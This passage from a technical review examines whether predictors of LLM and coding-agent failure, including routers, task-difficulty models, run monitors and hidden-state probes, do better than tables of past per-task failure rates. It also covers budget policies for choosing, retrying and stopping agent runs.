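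Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 queries to 302,000, used a larger embedding model and adjusted that model for routing. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight learned routers by only 1.24 percentage points, to 69.38%. kNN gained 0.49 points and reached the same accuracy with the extra data and larger embedding model, but without the adjustment for routing. The learned routers ranked models better than before, with an average concordance of 0.680 against at most 0.667, but were no more accurate than kNN.

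### Why the oracle figure is too high

Routing studies often compare routers with an oracle, which counts a query as answered correctly if any of the models got it right. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for 20 small models on 15 datasets and for 13 larger models on 10.

| Method | Accuracy, small models | Accuracy, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% | 53.45% |
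| Best single model | 68.01% | 65.96% |
| Best router | 71.94% | 68.58% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10% | 69.16% |
| Oracle | 91.64% | 85.66% |

The best router for the small models was Avengers, which sorts queries into 64 clusters and picks models by their past results in each cluster, so it is in effect a rate table with 64 rows. A router with about 14 billion trained parameters scored 71.88%, almost exactly the same as Avengers. Choosing the best model for each dataset would have scored slightly higher than either, but that choice requires knowing the test results. Li and colleagues suggest that much of routers' gains may come from recognizing broad subjects, such as mathematics or code.

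Much of the gap of about 20 points between the best router and the oracle may be impossible to close. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and nothing in a question indicates which model will be right. If their errors are independent, at least one is right 75% of the time, but no router can do better than 50%. Adding models widens the gap. If 20 models guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one would be right on 99.7% of them, although each would be right only 25% of the time. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the oracle scored 97% with the small models, while none of those models scored above 60%.

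Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, state the point formally. Let Z be the information the router has before any model answers. Then

max P(model correct) ≤ E[max P(model correct | Z)] ≤ P(at least one model correct)

Each maximum is taken over the models, and E is the average over queries. The left side is the accuracy of the best single model, and the right side is the oracle's. The middle term is the accuracy of the best possible router. Nobody knows that value, and neither a large oracle gap nor the failure of existing routers shows whether a better router is possible.

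Some of the gap between the oracle and the best router could come from luck in a single answer. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by sampling ten answers from each model and counting the model as correct if most were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained. This rules out most of the luck that varies from one answer to the next, but not consistent guessing. A model that guesses option B every time on a question will always be right or always be wrong, and the question may not help predict which.

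Shihab and colleagues also tested how much of the gap routers can close, using eight models with up to 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks of 200 to 300 questions each. Their baseline was a small rate table that picked the best model for each benchmark from earlier results. The oracle beat this table by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points. The best router, a fine-tuned language model, beat it by 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's lead. This meant three to eight extra correct answers per benchmark.

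With so few questions, a small lead can easily be luck, especially for a router picked as the best of several. Shihab and colleagues therefore calculated 95% intervals that allow for this selection. They compared 11 policies, including eight that each always used one model and three routers. The interval for the best policy's gain over the best single model ran from zero to between 12 and 21 points, depending on the benchmark, so the test neither established a gain from routing nor ruled out a large one.

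### New tasks and new benchmarks

Routers can rely on local base rates because they have thousands of past results on similar queries. A new kind of task may have no such results, in which case a predictor has to estimate the difficulty from the task itself.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predicted which models would fail on which tasks by rating the abilities that each question demands. Their question set, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A language model rated every question on 18 scales, most of them from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, scientific knowledge and attention. It also rated how hard the answer would be to guess. For example, a question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for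 understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

For each of 15 language models, the researchers fitted a random forest that predicted success from the 19 ratings. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings of the question and with a language model fine-tuned on the question's text. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates.

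| Test | Measure | Ability ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New questions from known tasks | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New tasks | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |

On known tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, but they gave more accurate probabilities. On new tasks, they also ranked questions better. When Zhou and colleagues held out whole benchmarks, the ratings' AUROC fell to about 0.75, while that of the other two methods fell much further. Once the ratings existed, fitting the random forest took four seconds per model, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to have a language model rate every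 question.

Each predictor covered a single model, so differences in ability between models could not inflate these AUROCs. Differences between tasks could still inflate them, because the test pooled questions from all 63 tasks. A table of each task's base rate would therefore have been a useful baseline for known tasks, but it could not have made predictions for new ones.

Ge and colleagues took a similar approach to coding agents. They first used IRT to estimate the difficulty of tasks with known results. They then used a linear regression to predict those difficulties from embeddings and from a language model's ratings of each task, such as how easy it is to check a solution. These features covered the code repository, the tests and the reference solution as well as the problem statement. For every new task, the baseline predicted each agent's average success rate.

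| Benchmark | AUROC, agent's average | AUROC, ratings of the problem statement only | AUROC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.841 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.763 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.787 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.792 |

The learned difficulties clearly help, but the realistic figure depends on what the user can give the predictor. A benchmark designer adding tasks to SWE-bench Verified has the tests and a reference solution, so 0.841 is realistic. A programmer deciding whether to give an agent an unsolved bug has no solution to provide, so 0.786 is closer to what she could expect. On GSO, which asks agents to make software run faster, predictions from the problem statement alone were no better than predictions from the agent's average.

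Predictions for a new benchmark were less accurate. The language model's ratings gave an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for the baseline. Adding embeddings to the ratings lowered both AUROCs, although it had helped slightly on new tasks from those benchmarks.

Krsteski and Meyer set a stricter test, which measured how well their predictor ranked the tasks within one benchmark by difficulty. Differences in ability between agents can raise AUROC but not this score. They had a language model reason about each task without attempting it. The predictor's features included the text of this reasoning and how uncertain smaller language models were about each next word in it. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for none) was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark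 and 0.225 when they did not. Using only the length of the task description gave 0.086 and 0.101 in the same two cases.

*Messier* (2026), which describes a later version of the same data, reports a similar pattern. Predictions from the task's text scored only slightly above the baseline for raw difficulty (0.484 against 0.465), but well above it for difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark (0.263 against −0.081).

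In a separate comparison by Krsteski and Meyer, a random forest, which is more flexible than linear regression, had the highest rank correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475, against 0.451 for linear regression) but the lowest on unfamiliar ones (0.130, against 0.295). The results varied widely between benchmarks, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but the order found here fits Hand's argument that the finer details of a model are the first to fail when conditions change.

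Krsteski and Meyer also suggest using these predictors to find faulty tasks, which should turn out harder or easier than predicted. In their two examples from SWE-bench Verified, agents solved a task whose description lacked necessary information 9% of the time, and one that models may have seen in training 72% of the time. But the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both, so the success rates alone would have identified the same two tasks.

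Predicted difficulties are most useful when collecting results would take a lot of computation. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that running each of 100 tasks ten times would take about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while predicting the difficulties would take about 4 million. A prediction can also serve as a starting point to be corrected by later results, much like the overall rate in shrinkage. Ge and colleagues tried this with new agents on SWE-bench Verified, using each agent's language model and scaffold to predict its ability. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, this prediction was as accurate as an estimate based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. After roughly 40 tasks, the prediction no longer made a difference.

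## Repeated runs: does a predictor read the run or the task?

An agent's actions partway through a task may show that it is heading for failure. For example, it may keep getting the same error message or edit files unrelated to the bug. A monitor is a learned predictor that uses the record of a run so far to estimate whether the run will fail, so that someone can stop it or step in. Runs are expensive enough to make this attractive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that running three leading models once on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs $715 to $935 per model.

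Published monitors often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. But the three-row table in the worked example scored 0.857 with no information about the current run, so a monitor could score that high just by recognizing hard tasks. To check for this, researchers need to compare failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, because task difficulty cannot explain why those runs ended differently.

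### How monitors work

*Dream2Discern* (2026) describes the prediction problem for teams of agents, and it is the same for a single agent. After each step, a monitor predicts the run's final outcome from the task and the record so far, including messages, actions and the results of tool calls. The monitor is usually trained on finished runs cut off at many different points, with each partial run labeled by how the whole run ended.

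Monitors differ mainly in what they extract from the record. EarlyEval counts events such as edits, tests and errors, and condenses the text of the agent's actions and the replies to them. If a benchmark supplies a reference solution, it also measures how much the agent's work overlaps with that solution. One set of boosted trees estimates the chance of success and another estimates the chance of failure. EarlyEval stops the run when either estimate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it stopped about 35% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly.

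*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) maps agent behavior. Each state on the map is the agent's latest type of action, such as searching or editing, and each link records how often one action followed another in past runs. The maps for 12 datasets had between 7 and 43 states. A run's surprise score is the average of −log₂(probability of each action given the one before), so unusual sequences score high. Boosted trees that used these scores and other facts about each state predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.941 on telecom support tasks and 0.799 on coding tasks. Both figures are for finished runs, when it is too late to intervene.

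Neither test rules out that the predictors mostly recognize hard tasks. Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on agents absent from its training data, but that data included other agents' runs of the same tasks, so the trees could learn how hard each task is. Using task difficulty is legitimate if the aim is to score a new agent cheaply on a fixed benchmark, but the natural baseline is then a table of each task's past failure rate. Removing the task description from EarlyEval's inputs made little difference, but details of the reference solution can also identify a task.

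### Splitting the AUROC

AUROC is an average over pairs of one failed and one successful run. Some pairs come from the same task and the same model, and the rest do not. Call the runs of one task by one model a group, and let group u have P failures and N successes. Then there are Σ PN same-group pairs, out of ΣP × ΣN pairs in all, and their share is

w = Σ PN / (ΣP × ΣN)

Write A_within for the average over same-group pairs, which is the within-task AUROC, and A_cross for the average over the others. The average over all pairs, the pooled AUROC, is then

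A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bugs from Django, a Python web framework. The same agent solved the first in nine of ten runs and the second in one of ten. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate would give every run of the easy task 0.1 and every run of the hard one 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success.

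| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| All | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. The within-task AUROC is 0.50, because all runs of a task get the same score, so every same-task pair is a tie. In the formula, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988, so A_pool = 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

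Leaving each run out of its own failure rate prevents leakage but ranks every failure below every success of the same task. On the easy task, the one failed run scores 0 because the other nine runs succeeded, while each successful run scores 1/9. The same thing happens on the hard task, so the within-task AUROC falls to 0 and the pooled AUROC to 0.81. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that the within-task AUROC of 0 is an artifact of the calculation and that 0.5 is still the right reference for a predictor with no information about the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid the artifact by leaving runs out only when they calculate pooled scores.

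With only two tasks, same-task pairs still have some influence, but if every group has the same number of runs, their weight w cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of groups, which is 0.2% for 500 tasks and one model. At that weight, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0 adds at most 0.001 to the pooled figure if the cross-task part stays the same. A monitor that detected failing runs would usually rank runs of different tasks better too, so a high pooled AUROC is compatible with that ability, but it is equally compatible with the monitor having no such ability.

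### Five sets of repeated runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for public collections in which the same model had attempted the same task repeatedly. They used five sets of runs, the last two from the same collection.

| Data | Models | Runs | Tasks | Groups with both outcomes | Same-group pairs (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
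| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | – |

In the four sets with a reported w, more than 99.93% of pairs compare runs from different groups. In the sets with only one model, those pairs all compare different tasks. On LiveClawBench, the two runs in a pair can also come from different models, but the difference in model matters less than the difference in task. The model's name alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.568, and adding it to the task's difficulty tier and domain raised the AUROC only from 0.826 to 0.845.

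The researchers then scored each run by its group's failure rate, a method they call a difficulty oracle. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, as high as that of any published monitor they had found. Its within-task AUROC is 0.500 by definition, because every run of a task gets the same score. A table of failure rates can therefore match the best published scores without being able to tell which run of a task will fail.

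They found much the same problem outside coding, on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks and the source of Cho and colleagues' telecom result. They scored each run by the failure rate of the other runs in its group. Across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent settings, the AUROC ranged from 0.752 to 0.901, with a median of 0.855.

### Past results against the current run

The LiveClawBench runs allow a direct contest between past results and the current run.

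| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the group's other runs | 0.894 | 0.103 | 0.350 |
| Current run | 0.726 | 0.211 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 | 0.340 |

Always forecasting the overall failure rate of 58.2% would give a Brier score of about 0.243. Forecasts from past results lower that score by about 58%. The learned predictor, using the current run, lowers it by about 13%, even though it had the whole run and not just the opening steps.

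The table of past results predicts failures better overall because it contains the outcomes of about two other attempts by the same model at the same task, which the predictor based on the current run lacks. The run-based predictor is better at identifying which of a model's runs at one task will fail, scoring 0.587 against the table's 0.5, which is fixed by definition.

A new task has no earlier attempts, so this table can't be used to predict its outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tried to predict failure on unfamiliar tasks from the words of the issue and the name of its code repository. This simple method, which used nothing from the run, had an AUROC of only 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Predictors that used the start of the run instead did better, scoring 0.686 on SWE-agent with the first five turns and 0.660 to 0.672 on SWE-rebench, depending on the number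 of turns.

However, word counts are a weak baseline. EarlyEval's features reached an AUROC of up to 0.72 on unfamiliar SWE-rebench tasks before the agent had taken a step. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues' difficulty model reached 0.786 using only the problem statement.

On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth, so the partial run's advantage probably did not come from distinguishing good runs from bad ones either. Differences between models cannot explain the advantage, because only one model produced these runs. The agent's first steps presumably reveal something about the task that the issue's wording does not, such as how many files the agent has to search. A monitor like this can be useful for estimating how difficult a new task is.

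### Run length and leakage

Many monitors use run length, directly or indirectly, because failed runs are often longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes task difficulty as a confounder, since hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that, in that study, failed runs were longer than successful ones across a single agent's tasks, but often shorter when different agents attempted the same task.

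In their own data, length barely helped to distinguish between runs of the same task. For the Laguna model, they fitted a predictor to three numbers: the length of the record in tokens, its logarithm, and the number of turns. After one, three, five and ten turns, this predictor beat those that used 2,048 numbers from inside the model by 0.03 to 0.09 in pooled AUROC. But its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, where 0.5 is chance. After a single turn, the length of the record must depend largely on the length of the task description, which is the same for every run of a task.

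The timing of a prediction can also leak a run's length into a test. Researchers often report how well a monitor does when a run is 25% or 50% complete, but nobody can identify those points without knowing how long the run will last. If one run takes 8 steps and another takes 80, a monitor tested at 25% receives 2 steps of the first and 20 of the second. The amount of text then reveals the final length, which would not be available to a monitor in real use.

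Cho and colleagues used such percentage checkpoints, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt their predictor to measure the leak. On finished SWE-agent runs, the copy scored 0.806, close to the published 0.799. At the 25% checkpoint it scored 0.630. When they instead cut off every run after the same number of turns, chosen to show the predictor about as much of the run, it scored 0.566, losing about half of its advantage over chance. Predicting from final length alone scored 0.614.

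Cho and colleagues report a case in which a base rate does better than their own monitor. A simple two-rule version of the monitor stopped SWE-agent runs when they were 32% complete on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of warnings that were right, was 0.904. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. F1 is a poor measure when most runs fail, because a monitor can score well by flagging everything. Accuracy has the same problem when few runs fail, because a monitor can score well by flagging nothing.

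### Hidden states and released monitors

As a language model produces each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which may contain signs of trouble that don't appear in the text of the run. A probe is a small predictor, usually a logistic regression, fitted to these numbers.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, report that probes predict failure from the first round of a run. They tested three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) in two text environments, TextCraft (where an agent makes items from recipes) and WebShop (where it shops online). After one round, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 and 0.81 in two of the three TextCraft cases. In one WebShop case it was only 0.591 after the first round but rose above 0.92 later. Predictors based on the agent's visible behavior were barely better than chance in the first round.

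The researchers kept all runs of a task on the same side of each split between training and test data. This prevents a probe from memorizing which tasks are hard, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks look like in general. Their main AUROCs are pooled across tasks. In the first round, at most 1% of pairs compared runs of the same task in TextCraft (100 tasks with eight runs each), and at most 0.5% did in WebShop (200 tasks with four runs each). The first-round results could therefore come almost entirely from task difficulty.

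Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested probes on repeated runs of the two Latent Programming Horizons models, after one, three, five and ten turns. The within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, and the best Qwen probe reached 0.551. The same hidden states predicted the repository and the length of the record almost perfectly, and a test feature containing the outcome scored 1.000, so the method could find a signal when there was one.

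Ruan and colleagues used different models and tasks, so these results do not refute theirs. The hidden states could also still contain some information about the run. The Laguna data had 142 groups with both outcomes, enough to make a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely, but 0.53 remains plausible. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so their data could show whether their own probes distinguish between runs of the same task.

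Other researchers' monitors did little better when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task. The copy of Cho and colleagues' predictor had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 on SWE-agent after one turn. On SWE-rebench, 14 variants of EarlyEval scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step. Even with the finished run, their within-task AUROC stayed below 0.58, while the pooled AUROC reached 0.77. Dubey's monitor, which learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them, reached 0.55 to 0.57 late in the run.

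### Reasoning traces

The same issue arises with language models that reason at length before answering. Researchers have reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for probes that predict whether the answer will be right, in some cases from the first four tokens. Bulut tested whether such early signals add any information beyond the question itself.

He ran two small models on 89 mathematics problems and committed to a written analysis plan before looking at the test results. The baseline used facts available before the model starts, such as the problem's official difficulty level, topic and text length. The fuller predictor added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, including the model's uncertainty about each next token. The gain in AUROC would count as a success only if its 95% interval excluded zero.

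On 33 held-out runs, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167. The result therefore did not meet the test's own criterion for success, and pre-registration kept Bulut from choosing a more favorable analysis afterwards. But the sample was small, and the interval includes both a small loss and a large gain, so the result is only weak evidence that early signals are useless.

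He had more data from public sources. For 192,315 answers by the DeepSeek-R1 model to 91,573 problems, he scored each answer by how often the model's other answers to the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other answer. This rate table had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the reasoning. On GPQA, with 256 answers to each of 64 science questions, the same method reached 0.917 for another model.

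Bulut then rebuilt the published probe most similar to his test, from David (2025), which had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. Bulut's version used 128 mathematics problems with 256 answers each and scored 0.849. He also compared answers to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers. There the probe scored 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed near chance at all ten points he checked, up to 512 tokens. This interval rules out all but a slight effect on average.

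The pooled AUROC also fell as the model wrote more, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32. A probe that detected how well the reasoning was going should have improved as the reasoning got longer. Bulut attributes the drop to traces of the question that remain in the earliest hidden states and fade as the answer grows.

He did find some information about individual answers in later, unplanned checks. When he removed each problem's average hidden state before fitting the probe, the within-problem AUROC was 0.556 after 32 tokens. When he fitted a separate probe to each problem, three of the 22 stood out, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the wrong answers were a quarter to a sixth as long as the right ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. But the three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers, so a monitor might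 catch this kind of failure very early and still miss most of the others.

### Hard issues and weak models

Many public results contain only one run of each task by each model, so nobody can calculate a within-task AUROC from them. Shi and Assunção (2026) studied data of this kind in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* Seven recent models each attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 994 of the 3,492 usable runs failed. Assunção also worked on the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

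The main predictors were logistic regressions on the words in the partial run, without the issue text or the model's name. The two comparison scores, which used nothing from the run, were the issue's difficulty (the share of 16 other models that failed it) and the model's failure rate on other issues. The figures below are AUROCs for the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps. The last three columns cover only pairs of runs on the same issue, and each pair compares two different models.

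| Predictor | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model identity | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Difficulty and model identity | 0.929 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.317 |
| Last eight steps of the run | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

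The predictors seem to have identified which model was running, perhaps from its style, and predicted that the weaker one would fail. They did well when the weaker model had failed and worse than chance when the stronger one had failed. Without the comparison with model identity, their AUROC of 0.61 on the same issue would look like evidence that they had detected something about the run.

A predictor could score below 0.5 in the last column and still pick up information about the run, because a strong tendency to favor the better model could hide it. So Shi and Assunção also tested whether adding the partial run to difficulty and model identity improved prediction. For the predictor that used the whole run so far, the pooled AUROC changed by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0.000). In all 18 versions they tried, including some based on a small language model, the change was statistically equivalent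 to zero, within a margin of 0.02 set in advance. Bulut also did not find a gain in a pre-registered test but could not rule out a large one, so Shi and Assunção's result is firmer.

Pooled AUROC is an insensitive measure here, however, because 99.66% of the pairs compare different issues. A second test was limited to pairs of runs on the same issue. Adding the partial run to model identity changed the AUROC by −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.002. This is better evidence, but the pairs still compare different models, so it does not show whether a predictor could separate a model's failed runs from its successful ones on the same issue.

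The difficulty score also has an unfair advantage on new issues, since it uses 16 other models' results on the same issue. The partial-run predictors were simple, and a better one might find something that word counts miss.

Shi and Assunção analyzed separate data in which two Llama models had each attempted 522 issues at least four times. Differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same issue by the same model accounted for 42%. That leaves plenty of variation for a monitor to explain, but some of it may be impossible to predict early. For example, if a model solves a task half the time and success depends on a choice at step 30, no monitor can do better than chance at step 5.

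### When the run becomes informative

The evidence for predicting individual runs is stronger later in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fitted predictors to the first turns of SWE-agent runs.

| Turns available | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

After 20 turns, the predictor gives the higher risk score to the failed run in about 65% of same-task pairs. But more than half of the runs have finished by then, and those still going may be easier to predict. To check for this, the researchers followed only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the signal does grow over the first ten turns.

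Failures were also easier to predict for weaker models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, capability and within-task AUROC had a rank correlation of −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These estimates are rough because the 1,000 same-group pairs average only about 60 per model, so chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.08. The results for the strongest models are therefore consistent with 0.5, but the weakest model's is clearly above it. In the SWE-agent data, the AUROC after ten turns was also higher for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters (0.636) than for the one with 405 billion (0.569).

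A weak model may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that has already failed, while a stronger model's failed attempt may look like a successful one until the final tests. This might help explain why Ruan and colleagues' small models seemed so predictable and why SWE-rebench, with its much larger model, gave almost no signal, though the models differed in more than capability.

The order of an agent's actions may also help predict failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found in paired comparisons that the order in which agents read code, changed it and checked the change consistently separated successes from failures.

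In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor to look for this kind of evidence. It is a small language model that receives the issue and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it partly on pairs of failed and successful runs of the same issue, matched by how far each run had progressed. They also trained it to estimate how many of the tests that the bug had broken would now pass. To get the data for this, they replayed the agent's commands and tested the unfinished code. The monitor makes no predictions in the first 20 steps, where they found its signals too noisy.

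They set each monitor's threshold so that it would wrongly stop about 5% of successful runs. On the model it was trained on, their monitor caught 30.5% of failures, while a rule based only on the number of steps caught 19.8%. They then removed inputs one at a time to see which mattered, this time allowing the monitor to stop 15% of successful runs.

| Inputs | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Issue and recent steps | 58.1% |
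| Recent steps without the issue | 48.5% |
| Issue without recent steps | 44.9% |

The issue text accounted for much of the monitor's performance without any description of the agent's recent steps, which added 13 percentage points. Some of that gain may reflect task difficulty, because these figures pool 100 test issues and the agent's steps can reveal how hard an issue is. Wang and colleagues collected 11 runs of every issue, which is enough to calculate how well their monitor separates failed from successful runs of the same issue.

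## Acting on predictions: stopping, retrying and choosing tasks

A prediction of failure is useful only if it leads to a better decision, and different decisions need different information. Shi and Assunção give three reasons why a coding agent might fail. The issue may be too hard for most models, so the user should stop or ask a person for help. The model may be too weak, and a stronger one might succeed. Or the model may usually solve the issue but have gone wrong this time, so another try would probably work. A table of past failure rates by task and model can show that an issue is hard or a model is weak. Recognizing a bad run requires evidence about the run itself, and an agent's first steps give monitors little of it.

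### Choosing tasks on a fixed budget

Suppose a team has 500 tasks and too few tokens to run them all. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared policies for allocating such a budget by replaying recorded runs. Each time a policy chose a task, they drew one of the model's recorded runs of that task at random, subtracted the tokens it had used from the budget and checked whether it had succeeded. They removed solved tasks from the pool. A policy's score was the number of tasks solved before the tokens ran out.

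The simplest policy, round-robin, takes the tasks in turn. Another policy ranks the tasks once and works down the list. Each task's rank depends on a different model's success rate on that task, divided by the average number of tokens used on that task. The ranking is therefore a rate table with one row per task.

Thompson sampling learns as it goes. For each task, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates:

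Beta(1 + successes so far, 1 + failures so far)

Before each run, Thompson sampling draws a success rate at random from each task's distribution, divides it by the task's cost and runs the task with the highest result. A task with few attempts has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again. After several failures, high draws become rare. The counts of successes and failures can also start from another model's results. If that model solved a task in eight of ten runs, the task starts at Beta(9, 3), with an average of 75%. As in shrinkage, the other model's runs serve as the imaginary cases.

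With 2 million tokens and the Qwen runs from Latent Programming Horizons, the policies solved the following numbers of tasks on average.

| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Round-robin | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking by another model's success rates | 166.6 |
| Ranking by Qwen's own true success rates | 172.9 |

The fixed ranking did so well because the same tasks were hard for both models in this collection. Their success rates on the 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86. A poorly matched reference class can make results worse. On SWE-rebench, Thompson sampling solved 52.5 tasks when it started with no information and 46.1 when it started from the results of the Llama models, which had used a different agent framework and failed far more often.

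Part of the gap between 53 and 162 arises because every policy except round-robin used each task's average token use, calculated from the complete record. A team starting from scratch would not have that information. The better policies also gained by putting off hard tasks, perhaps forever, which suits a team that wants to solve as many tasks as possible but doesn't help someone who needs a particular bug fixed.

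### Stopping runs early

An alarm can save tokens by ending a run that would have failed, but a false alarm throws away a success that is partly paid for. Let q be the chance that the current run will succeed and c its expected remaining cost. Let s and C be the success rate and full cost of the best alternative run. Stopping makes sense if

q/c < s/C

Suppose the alternative run succeeds 60% of the time, both runs would use the same total number of tokens, and the current run has used a quarter of its tokens. The team should then stop the current run only if its chance of success has fallen below 45%.

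Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early stopping on the Laguna runs, using half of the 500 tasks to set alarm thresholds and the other half to compare policies. Their monitor was a copy of Cho and colleagues' predictor, which judged each run after five turns. Stopping runs that triggered an alarm, without choosing tasks by difficulty, solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget. This policy did no better than round-robin without a monitor. Thompson sampling with the alarms solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling alone, but every 95% interval for the difference included zero.

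The study simulated monitors with chosen levels of within-task AUROC to find out how good a monitor would have to be. Adding one to Thompson sampling helped only once its AUROC reached about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, or about 0.84 with 10 million. Real monitors reach only 0.50 to 0.55 this early. The required AUROC falls as the budget grows, presumably because a small budget goes mostly to tasks the model is likely to solve, which leaves few failures to stop. When the simulated monitors made more of their mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million.

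A replay can only use recorded runs in which nobody interfered with the agent. If all ten recorded runs of a task failed, the task's success rate in the replay is zero, although an eleventh run might have succeeded. The results also depend on one monitor that acted after five turns. They apply most directly to teams with records of earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks.

Wang and colleagues had more success with FailFast, their monitor that raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. With the threshold set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agent models, while a rule based only on the number of steps saved 10.0% to 12.0%.

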